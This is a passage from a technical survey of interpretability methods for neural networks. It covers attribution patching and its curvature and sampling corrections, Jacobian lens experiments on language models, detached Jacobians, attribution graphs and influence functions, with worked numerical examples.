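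Integrated gradients with 32 points, computed separately for each component, had a correlation above 0.9995 with the measured effects for every seed. McCann notes that completeness guarantees this agreement up to numerical error, but it still makes a bug in the gradient code an unlikely cause of the failure. He repeated the comparison on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found correlations of 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients. Six layers are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, but the linear estimates were also 10 to 100 times too small. This is probably in part because patching a whole layer is a much larger change than patching one neuron.

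### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of queries and keys when the softmax is on a flat part of its curve. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, which linearises only the part of the network after the softmax. For a patched query, it recomputes the attention weights exactly from the new query and the clean keys, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the score with respect to them.

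A patched key is harder to handle because every later token may attend to it. But for each of those tokens, only one input to the softmax changes. If the key had weight p and its dot product with the query changes by d, its new weight is

p′ = p·eᵈ / (1 − p + p·eᵈ)

and all the other weights shrink or grow in proportion to fill the rest. With updates of this kind, the repair for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. In the logistic example, where the patch moves the input from 4 to −4, p is 0.982 and d is −8, so p′ is 0.018. The repaired estimate is −0.964, which is exactly right because that example has no other nonlinearity.

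The same idea works for neurons without extra computation. Patching a neuron's value before or after its nonlinearity has the same true effect, but an estimate that starts after the nonlinearity has one less nonlinear function to approximate. Zhang and Wang tested this on Pythia-2.8B and found a median error of 35.4% for values before the nonlinearity and 6.2% for values after it.

AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.80 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.20. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 25%, the two parts cancel and the estimate is 0. To prevent this, AtP* recomputes the estimate once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, adds up the absolute values, and divides by the number of layers minus one. In an 11-layer network, removing the layer that carries the indirect path gives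 an estimate of 1.00, and all the other estimates are 0, so the result is 0.1. This is half the true effect, but the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. The method needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

On Pythia-12B, the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. The cancellation repair improved the estimates for a few neurons whose effects the plain method had badly underestimated. For two of the three most prominent, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. The cancellation repair is less useful when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

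Kramár and colleagues treat all these estimates as a way to decide what to patch first, then run activation patching on the top candidates, which exposes any that were overrated. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) show why this check is necessary in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. They looked for neurons in Llama 3.2 that would make it translate English words into French without being given examples. They tested a sample of the 16 neurons with the largest predicted increase in the correct answer's score, and some lowered the score instead, even though the predictions used a modified gradient that is supposed to be more stable than the plain one. When they changed two neurons in different layers together, the best strength for one depended on the other, so even accurate estimates of single effects wouldn't simply add up.

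Patching the top candidates doesn't reveal important components that the estimate ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues look for these by patching random subsets of the remaining components. If effects roughly add up, a component's effect can be estimated as the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

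### Adding the curvature

Instead of repairing particular nonlinearities, Zhang and Wang estimate the error itself. For a smooth network, the approximation error of attribution patching is

E = Δ − Δ̂ = ½δᵀHδ + Φ

where H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the patched activation and Φ is the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along the path, Φ is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6 in size.

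The Hessian H is too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only its product with δ. The method computes the gradient and keeps the computation graph. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiates the result to obtain Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ is the curvature term, and adding half of it to Δ̂ gives the corrected estimate.

The same term provides a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

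R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A small score means the correction is small compared with the estimate, and a score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In the logistic example, the estimate is −0.141 and the correction, half the curvature term, is −0.545, so R is 3.9 and the estimate can't be trusted.

For long patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps, compute the gradient and curvature at the start of each step, and add up the results. The limit on the remaining error falls with K². For the logistic patch, where the true change is −0.964, this gives:

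| Method | Estimate | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.141 | −0.823 |
| Correction, 1 step | −0.686 | −0.278 |
| Correction, 2 steps | −1.207 | 0.243 |
| Correction, 4 steps | −0.989 | 0.025 |
| Correction, 8 steps | −0.970 | 0.006 |

The second step hardly helps, because it starts at the steepest point of the curve, where the curvature is zero, and uses that slope for the whole step. The error falls as the theory predicts only with four or more steps. Integrated gradients is more accurate here for the same computation. Each correction step takes two backward passes, so two steps take as much computation as four gradients. Averaging four gradients, taken at the midpoints of four equal steps, gives −0.967.

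A single correction can also make the estimate worse. If the patch goes from 2 to −4, the true change is −0.863 and attribution patching gives −0.630. The correction moves the estimate to −2.069, even though the output can fall by at most 0.881.

The reliability score can also miss errors. For a patch from 0 to −8, attribution patching estimates a change of −2.0, but the true change is −0.5. The curvature at 0 is zero, so R is 0 and the estimate appears perfectly reliable. All of the error is in Φ. Zhang and Wang estimated limits on Φ by comparing the curvature at three points along each path. The actual remainder exceeded its limit for about 18% of the component and prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B. These limits aren't guaranteed because three points can miss the place where curvature changes fastest, a problem CLEVER also had.

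Zhang and Wang argue that repairs like AtP* are incomplete because most of the error comes from the network downstream, not from the nonlinearity next to the patch. Their evidence is that a neuron's own curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature of the score, and that using it as a correction produced errors above 750%. But let f be the neuron's nonlinearity, z its input and h = f(z) its output. By the chain rule, the curvature of the score is

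M′(h)·f″(z) + M″(h)·f′(z)²

The local correction ½f″(z)δ² omits the factor M′(h), which measures how much the score depends on the neuron, so it would fail even if all the curvature were local. Median error drops from 35.4% to 6.2% after the nonlinearity, which suggests that most of the error for neurons is local. AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly, so it doesn't rely on local curvature.

### How much the correction helps

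Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. Their main measure takes the five components with the largest true effects, averages the absolute errors of their estimates, and divides by the range of the true effects. Some of the results for attention heads were:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | 1 step | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.41% | 0.62% | not tested |
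| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

In the fourth row, one correction step more than doubled the error, as in the patch from 2 to −4. With five steps, the error was only slightly below its original value.

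The paper reports that one step reduces this top-five error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but its table doesn't support that range. In the 13 combinations where one step helped, the reduction ranged from 4% to 92%, and only one was above 62%. The reported range matches a different table in the appendix, which gives the median error over all components and prompts. For example, one step cuts the median error in GPT-2 from 5.1% to 1.3%.

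Most heads have small effects and small errors, so they determine the median error, while a circuit study depends on the few heads with large effects. The choice of measure can change which method looks more accurate. GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the softmax, had a lower error than attribution patching on Pythia-410M's heads in one comparison but a higher top-five error on all three of that model's tasks.

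The factual completion results are puzzling. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact patching effect as the number of points grows, which is why Zhang and Wang call it the accuracy ceiling. But with ten points its error on Pythia-410M was 63.91%, almost the same as that of the five-step correction. On the IOI task with the same model, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error from 17.26% to 18.47%. If two methods that follow the whole path agree with each other but not with the reference value, curvature is probably not the main cause of the remaining error. The estimates and the reference may not correspond to exactly the same intervention.

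The correction helps with some heads. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest effect on the IOI task, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. The head's reliability score is 1.32. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A researcher who keeps the top 20 heads would now include it, though the estimate is still little more than half the true effect.

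Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score as a warning by comparing it with the true errors of 3,600 estimates in Pythia-410M, counting an error above 50% as a failure. With a threshold of 0.3, the score caught 89% of the failures (its recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were failures (its precision). Out of 100 estimates, it would flag 40, of which about 14 are failures, and pass 60, of which about 2 are failures. The score is therefore more reliable when it passes an estimate than when it flags one. In another test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so users can't assume that the share flagged or the error rates will be similar for other components and prompts.

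### When an exact patch takes less computation

An exact patch takes one forward pass. A Hessian-vector product for a single component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, so the correction takes more computation than the exact patch it would replace. Integrated gradients for a single component also takes more computation than an exact patch. Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten integration points for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas patching every head exactly would take 1,024 forward passes.

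The correction saves computation only if one product serves all components at once. Zhang and Wang describe such a shortcut, and on Pythia-410M it took 2.2 seconds per prompt, against 0.8 for attribution patching. But a product with all the patches together also includes the interactions between them. The share belonging to component i is

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over all other components j

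and only the first term belongs to patching component i alone. In later work on Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared the size of these two parts for the IOI task. With all 1,152 heads included, the interaction terms, combined as the square root of their summed squares, were typically 77 times as large as the head's own term. The accuracy results count the cost for each head separately, so they may not apply to the fast version.

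The later paper also timed the methods on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 in each layer. The gradient-based corrections were applied only to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates. The error is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute true effects, and the times are in seconds per layer:

| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
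| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 | 1.828% | 0.28 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 | 1.725% | 1.29 |
| Curvature correction, 1 step | 1.321% | 18.69 | 1.758% | 18.70 |
| Curvature correction, 4 steps | 1.314% | 131.52 | 1.757% | 131.57 |
| Integrated gradients, 4 points | 1.313% | 73.76 | 1.757% | 73.31 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 |

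Correcting the estimates for 256 neurons with curvature, in four steps, took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons exactly. Forward passes are easy to run in large batches, and Zhang and colleagues found that on another model one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. Four-point integrated gradients matched the accuracy of the four-step correction in little more than half the time. Anyone who can run exact patches in batches has little reason to use curvature to correct neurons one by one.

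### Correcting many estimates from a few exact patches

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed Guided-AP, which samples the errors in the estimates. Measuring one component's effect exactly shows how far off its estimate was, and if other components have similar errors, the same measurement can improve their estimates too.

For a single prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimates, sort the components by absolute size and divide them into eight equal groups.
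2. Draw 64 components, equally from each group, and patch them exactly.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to every estimate that hasn't been measured.
4. Spend the remaining 192 exact patches on the largest estimates.

The median works better than the mean because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, which is close to four of the five errors, while the mean is 0.204, which is close to none of them. The median gave lower errors in all nine combinations of model and task.

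The sample also has to include components with small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 largest estimates and shifted the rest by it, the result was worse than no shift in eight of the nine combinations. For Gemma on the IOI task, the shift nearly doubled the error.

Guided-AP reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to run exact patches for the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. They came mostly from thousands of neurons with small effects. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP is more useful for studies that need accurate effect sizes than for those that need only the top candidates.

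Part of the gain may come from rounding. Zhang and colleagues rescored the same estimates against reference values whose final step used 64-bit arithmetic instead of 32-bit. The reduction in error fell from 17.4% to 10.1% on Gemma's IOI task, and from 17.5% to 8.2% on Qwen3-32B's factual completion. This is probably because every measured effect subtracts the same clean score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all the effects by the same amount. Applying the same correction to every effect then removes some of this rounding error along with the error of the linear estimate. The method still did better in every case, but the lower figures better reflect how much approximation error it removes.

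A second version of Guided-AP corrects estimates averaged over many prompts. It makes 1,600 exact measurements on a separate set of prompts, computes each attention head's average error, and adds that to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B. These reductions are relative to attribution patching with no correction and no exact patches, so they are not directly comparable with the 17% to 26% reductions for single prompts.

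The results on other tasks were mixed. For subject-verb agreement, Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish that the correction reduced the error, and for IOI on Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. The correction can fail this condition because the method measures each head mainly on prompts where the head's estimated effect is large. Suppose a head's error is −0.4 on those prompts, which make up a fifth of the total, and 0.1 on the rest. Its average error is zero, but the method would apply a correction of −0.4. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias, but it would leave fewer measurements for the heads with large effects.

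Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would take roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the computation used by the extra measurements. In shorter analyses, it is more useful to put that computation toward exact patching of the components with the largest estimated effects.

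## Averaged Jacobians and linearised copies of language models

Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of changing one component on one prompt. Other methods replace a whole stretch of a language model with a linear map, so that researchers can study the map instead of the network. The map may be an average over many prompts, or it may describe a single prompt with parts of the network held fixed. Either kind of map can be exact in one respect and still badly misrepresent how the model responds to a change.

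### Reading activations through an average

At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns this vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Applying W_U to an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, often gives nonsense because the vector isn't yet in the form that W_U was trained to decode.

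Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, address this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The average runs over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, they compute

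lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

and list the tokens with the highest scores. Here norm is the model's final normalisation step. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In a single context with Jacobian K, a tiny change δ moves the final residual stream by Kδ, so its average effect across contexts is exactly J_ℓδ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses this to show that, to first order, a token's lens vector is the direction that raises the token's score fastest on average across contexts. But the average may be wrong for each individual context, since effects of opposite sign cancel.

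The readout also goes beyond what the derivation supports, because the lens multiplies J_ℓ by the whole activation rather than by a small change from a known point.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the local view behind a Jacobian with a global one, in which a single linear map is fitted to all activations by least squares. The two views coincide if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, because the average slope then equals the slope of the best linear fit (Stein's lemma). Real activations have heavy tails and a few enormous values, so the lemma doesn't strictly apply, and the two slopes can differ greatly. For example, if an activation is 4 on half the prompts and −4 on the rest, and feeds into the logistic function, the slope is 0.018 at both values. The least-squares line, which joins the two outputs, has a slope of 0.12, nearly seven times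 as steep.

### Swapping concepts in the real model

Since the derivation doesn't guarantee that the readouts are meaningful, the evidence for the lens has to come from experiments. Gurnee and colleagues tested it mainly by changing activations in the original model and letting the remaining layers run as usual. To replace one concept with another, they:

1. take the lens vectors of the two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant";
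2. work out how much of each vector the activation contains;
3. exchange the two amounts and leave everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

After this swap, the model's top answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

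The vector for "spider" might partly contain the answer 8, in which case the swap would bypass the model's reasoning. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors of the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests the model used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

In another test, they built a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each vector into a combination of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of prompts, and on 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions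 at later layers. This is good evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses.

Agreement with the model's final output is a more obvious test of the Jacobian lens, but a poor one for a method meant to reveal intermediate steps. The lens would have failed it. The tuned lens, an earlier method that trains a linear map for each layer to predict the final output, predicts the next token best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Yet on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens was the best of the three at finding those concepts. Removing its directions also changed the output about twice as much on the multi-step prompts.

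The swaps test whether a direction matters, but not whether the Jacobian predicts the size of its effect. In an experiment with countries, months, animals and number words, an ordinary swap, which exchanges the coordinates exactly, gave the right answer in 76 of 192 trials. A swap of twice the strength did so in 101, so the ordinary swap was often too weak to change the answer. Failures were concentrated among concepts whose lens vectors were barely active before the swap, perhaps because the model represents them in directions that no single token's vector matches. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

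### Which directions survive averaging

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. Suppose the Jacobian stretches two directions by 1 and 0.1 in one context, and by 0.1 and 1 in another. In each context, one direction matters ten times as much as the other, but the average stretches both equally, by 0.55. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which every matrix has the same steeply falling singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions), but the singular values of the average become equal as the number of matrices grows.

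They also looked for the problem in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last, using 96 prompts that ranged from Wikipedia articles in six languages to recipes and contracts. They plotted the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian in two dimensions, together with those of the average Jacobian. The average did not look like a typical member of the group. They also used similar plots to compare the principal directions.

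These plots support the objection, but they don't show how badly the average Jacobian predicts a response along the directions the lens uses. They also cover only the effect on the next position, whereas the lens averages over many positions. The researchers could get a more useful measurement from the same Jacobians by applying each one to the lens vectors and comparing the results with those from the average Jacobian.

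Ostrow and colleagues go on to explain what the average does capture. For an input direction v of length 1, the length of the average response is the product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a is the average length of the response. The lag coherence ρ_τ measures how far the responses at different later positions point the same way, and the context coherence ρ_c does the same for responses in different contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. A direction with a magnitude of 2, a lag coherence of 0.5 and a context coherence of 0.1 gets a value of 0.1. A direction with a magnitude of only 0.3 but both coherences equal to 1 gets 0.3, so it ranks higher in the average.

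The formula explains how a lens can be useful even if its matrix resembles no individual Jacobian. Averaging keeps directions with a consistent effect and largely cancels the rest. A concept can therefore be very important on some prompts and still be faint in the lens if its effect depends on the context. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by averaging can account for almost all or almost none of the variance in the activations. This fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that combinations of a few lens vectors never explain more than 10% of that variance.

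To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track three hidden variables that the input reveals only occasionally. They varied how long each variable persists, how fast it rotates through its values, or how often the input shows it inverted. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order, with one exception among the runs that varied rotation. The theory's predicted values were less accurate. For a variable shown inverted half the time, the theory predicts a context coherence of 0, but the transformers' value was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy models with an easy task, so it is unclear how well the three factors explain the lens in a large model.

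### When the map has to reach further

Jacobians cancel more when averaged as the distance between layers grows, because they can diverge further with each extra layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured this on models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a block of four layers 16 times in these experiments. The comparison model was Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 layers.

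Jacobian sizes here are on a scale where a map that leaves its input unchanged has size 1. Close to the target layer in Ouro, single-prompt Jacobians had sizes of 1.3 to 1.5 and their average had a size of 1.24, so little cancelled in the averaging. More than one loop away from the target layer, the average had a size of only 0.13 to 0.3.

However, a small average can still preserve a concept. Wang and Reid gave the models a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Qwen, over a distance of 39 layers, the mapped activation predicted the model's final token only 2% of the time, but "Italy" was still readable. Between two loops of Ouro, the mapped activation had a higher cosine similarity to the real one (0.31 to 0.45, against 0.19 in Qwen), but "Italy" was no longer readable. Overall similarity is therefore a poor test of whether a particular concept survives. This comparison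 covers only one concept in one riddle, but interventions on many prompts also show that the lens stops working at certain distances.

Ouro's training makes the state at the end of each loop predict the next token. Wang and Reid think the next loop then rebuilds the intermediate concepts from that state. Swapping concepts throughout loops 2 to 4 gave the intended answer in 38% of trials, close to Qwen's 42%. Swapping them in only one loop succeeded in 21% to 29%. In Huginn, swaps worked only within about two repetitions of the layer the lens was fitted to. Moving the swap one lens window earlier reduced its success rate to 3%.

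As a control, Wang and Reid removed the direction of an unrelated word, which never changed a correct answer in any of the three models. Removing the direction of the relevant concept left only 61% to 72% of correct answers intact. The effect therefore depends on the chosen direction, but this kind of control does not test how accurate the linear map is over longer distances.

For a single prompt, the chain rule lets us multiply two short-range maps to get a long-range one. Multiplying their averages over many prompts may not give the average long-range map, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. For example, if two factors are both 1 on half the prompts and both −1 on the rest, their product is always 1, but each factor averages 0. Wang and Reid measured the cosine similarity between the product of the short-range averages and the long-range average.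 It was 0.94 to 1.00 for Ouro when they split the map at the end of a loop, 0.69 to 0.95 for Qwen, and 0.25 to 0.84 for Huginn. This check takes little computation and is useful for anyone who wants to combine lenses.

Wang and Reid also argue that the lens can't detect a concept that isn't currently influencing the next token. When they asked the models to bring a concept to mind, it was no more readable than unrelated ones. But their explanation is doubtful because the lens matrix comes from other prompts and doesn't change with the current one. A concept that isn't influencing the next token can still show up if its direction usually affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and the lens showed "orange". Wang and Reid's result may have more to do with the models or the instructions.

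### An exact copy of one output

The detached Jacobian avoids averaging altogether. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs a separate linear map for each prompt that reproduces the model's output vector almost perfectly. He does this by treating parts of the network as constants when computing derivatives:

- in each normalisation layer, the number that the vector is divided by;
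- in each attention head, the attention weights;
- in each gated activation function, the nonlinear factor.

These parts keep the values they had on the prompt, and what remains of the network is linear. Many open models have no bias terms, so there is no constant left over either, and the output is

y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors that represent the input tokens. For versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the relative error was about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit.

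Golden states that the match holds only at the input itself and that the matrices change a great deal a short distance away. So although the name suggests otherwise, these models are not linear near the input in the way that a ReLU network is linear inside one of its regions. Because the detached Jacobian ignores how the frozen factors respond to a change in the input, it can be wrong for arbitrarily small changes, where an ordinary Jacobian is accurate.

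A single unit of SwiGLU, the gated activation in Llama 3, shows why. It multiplies two numbers a and b, which are both computed from the input, and a third factor s(a), where s is the logistic function. If a = 2 and b = 1, the output is 2 × 0.881 × 1 = 1.762. Golden freezes a·s(a), but freezing s(a) and b would also leave a linear function:

| Linear map | Coefficients of a and b | Output at a = 2, b = 1 | Predicted change if a falls by 0.1 |
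|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a·s(a) | 0 and 1.762 | 1.762 | 0 |
| Freeze s(a) and b | 0.881 and 0 | 1.762 | −0.088 |
| Ordinary Jacobian | 1.091 and 1.762 | 3.943 | −0.109 |
| Actual unit | none | 1.762 | −0.109 |

The first two maps both reproduce the output exactly, but one attributes it entirely to b and the other entirely to a. Only the ordinary Jacobian predicts the change correctly. Its output in the third column is wrong because the Jacobian gives only the slope of the tangent, and the constant term is missing. That error isn't evidence against the Jacobian.

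For any function and any nonzero input x with output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² is a linear map that takes x exactly to y. A reconstruction error of 10⁻⁶ is therefore a useful check on the code, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves linearly. Justifying the detached Jacobian requires showing that holding those particular factors fixed helps explain the computation.

Golden argues that the neighbourhood of an input matters less in language models because tokens correspond to separate points, with no valid inputs in between. But an explanation usually has to cover what would happen if a word were different, and replacing a word moves the input to another of these points. The matrix for the original prompt doesn't predict the result.

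He also used a detached Jacobian to steer models. He took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied it to a new prompt and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. His examples from three models suggest that the matrix contains information about the concept, but they don't show whether it predicts the model's response. A direct test would replace tokens in a sample of prompts and compare the actual change in output with the change that the original matrix predicts.

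### Graphs of a partly frozen model

Attribution graphs also describe one prompt at a time and hold attention fixed, but they divide the computation into parts that people can try to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, first train a replacement for the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons between attention layers. The replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, computes a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and uses them to reconstruct the MLPs' output.

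For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at the values the original model computed. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier features and the token vectors, plus constants. Each weighted contribution becomes an edge in the graph. Each feature still has a threshold, so the graph is linear only while the same features stay active.

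The transcoder doesn't reconstruct the MLPs perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the part of the MLP output that the features failed to reconstruct on that prompt. The copy then matches the original model exactly, as the detached Jacobian does. For the same reason as with the Jacobian, the match is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a change, since even a poor transcoder would match exactly with large enough error terms.

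Suppose an MLP output is 10, with 7 reconstructed by the features and 3 supplied by the error term. Switching off a feature that contributes 5 reduces the copy's output to 5, because the error term stays at 3. In the original model, the part the features miss may depend on the same information and fall from 3 to 1, which would reduce the output to 3. The graph would then predict a change of −5 when the actual change is −7.

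Frozen attention causes a different error. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with a value of 1, and all other tokens have a value of 0. If a change upstream halves the first token's value, the graph predicts that the head's output will fall from 0.9 to 0.45. But if the change also lowers that token's weight to 0.5, the output falls to 0.25. The graph can describe what information the head moves, but not why the head attends to that token.

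Holding attention fixed can be harmless, or even helpful, for finding influential directions. When Gurnee and colleagues computed the Jacobian lens this way, its directions sometimes had larger effects on Sonnet 4.5 than those of the standard lens. Freezing attention is a more serious omission in a graph meant to explain an answer that depends on where the model attends.

Detecting either error requires changing a feature's contribution in the original model, letting later layers respond, and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs with this kind of intervention. Perturbing the frozen copy can't reveal either error because it would only confirm the weights used to draw the graph.

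Running each intervention twice would also show where an error comes from. In the first run, the researcher freezes the original model's attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt, but lets the MLPs respond normally. Any disagreement with the graph must come from the transcoder, its error terms, or features that switch on or off. In the second run, everything responds. The difference between the two runs is the effect of freezing attention and normalisation. If it accounts for most of the error, training a better transcoder won't help much.

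## Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions estimate how a network would have turned out with different training data, without retraining it, whereas patching and linearised copies describe a network that has already been trained. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted a technique from robust statistics that uses gradients and Hessian-vector products instead of retraining. Zhang and Wang also use Hessian-vector products to correct patching estimates.

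### One Newton step from the trained model

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a training example z, and J(θ) the average loss over all N examples. Training has found the parameters θ* that minimise J. The estimate then takes three steps:

1. Reweight the example. Lowering its weight by ε changes the objective to J(θ) − εL(z, θ), and ε = 1/N removes it.
2. Take one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation. The gradient of J is zero at θ*, so the gradient of the new objective there is −ε∇L(z, θ*). With H the Hessian of J, the parameters move by εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).
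3. Read off the change in an output f, such as the loss on a test example, from its gradient.

For the removal of z, this gives

f(θ₋z) − f(θ*) ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

If f is a test loss, a positive value means that removing z would increase the loss, so z was helpful. The product H⁻¹∇f can be computed once and reused for every training example. Finding the most influential examples still requires a backward pass over the whole dataset, but no retraining.

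| Assumption | Why the derivation needs it | In neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training has converged | The gradient of J has to be zero at θ* | Usually false, because training often stops early |
| The loss is convex, at least near θ* | H has to be invertible, and strict convexity everywhere would make retraining find the same minimum | Usually false, because H can have zero or negative eigenvalues and there are many minima |
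| The reweighting is small | The response has to be nearly linear | Plausible for one example among many, doubtful for large groups |
| A tractable substitute for H is accurate | Nobody can invert H for a large network | Depends on the method and the architecture |

The usual substitute is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G + λI. G combines the first derivatives of the network's outputs with the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, so adding the damping λ to every eigenvalue makes the matrix invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies this substitution to language models.

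### The mean of five numbers

The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)². Here θ* is 4, the curvature is 1, and the estimated effect of removing z is (4 − z)/5:

| Removed | True change in the mean | Estimate | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 10 | −2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

All the other assumptions hold exactly, so the whole error comes from the size of the removal. The estimated effect of removing 4 is 0 because 4 equals the mean. But after 10 is removed, the mean is 2.5, and removing 4 lowers it by another 0.5. Adding the separate estimates misses this interaction.

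Removing k of N numbers changes their mean by N/(N − k) times the influence estimate, because the estimate ignores that removing the numbers also removes their share of the curvature. The factor is negligible for one number in a million, but it is 2 for half the data. Because the factor is the same for every group of size k, estimates for equally large groups correlate perfectly with the true changes, even when every estimate is half as large as it should be.

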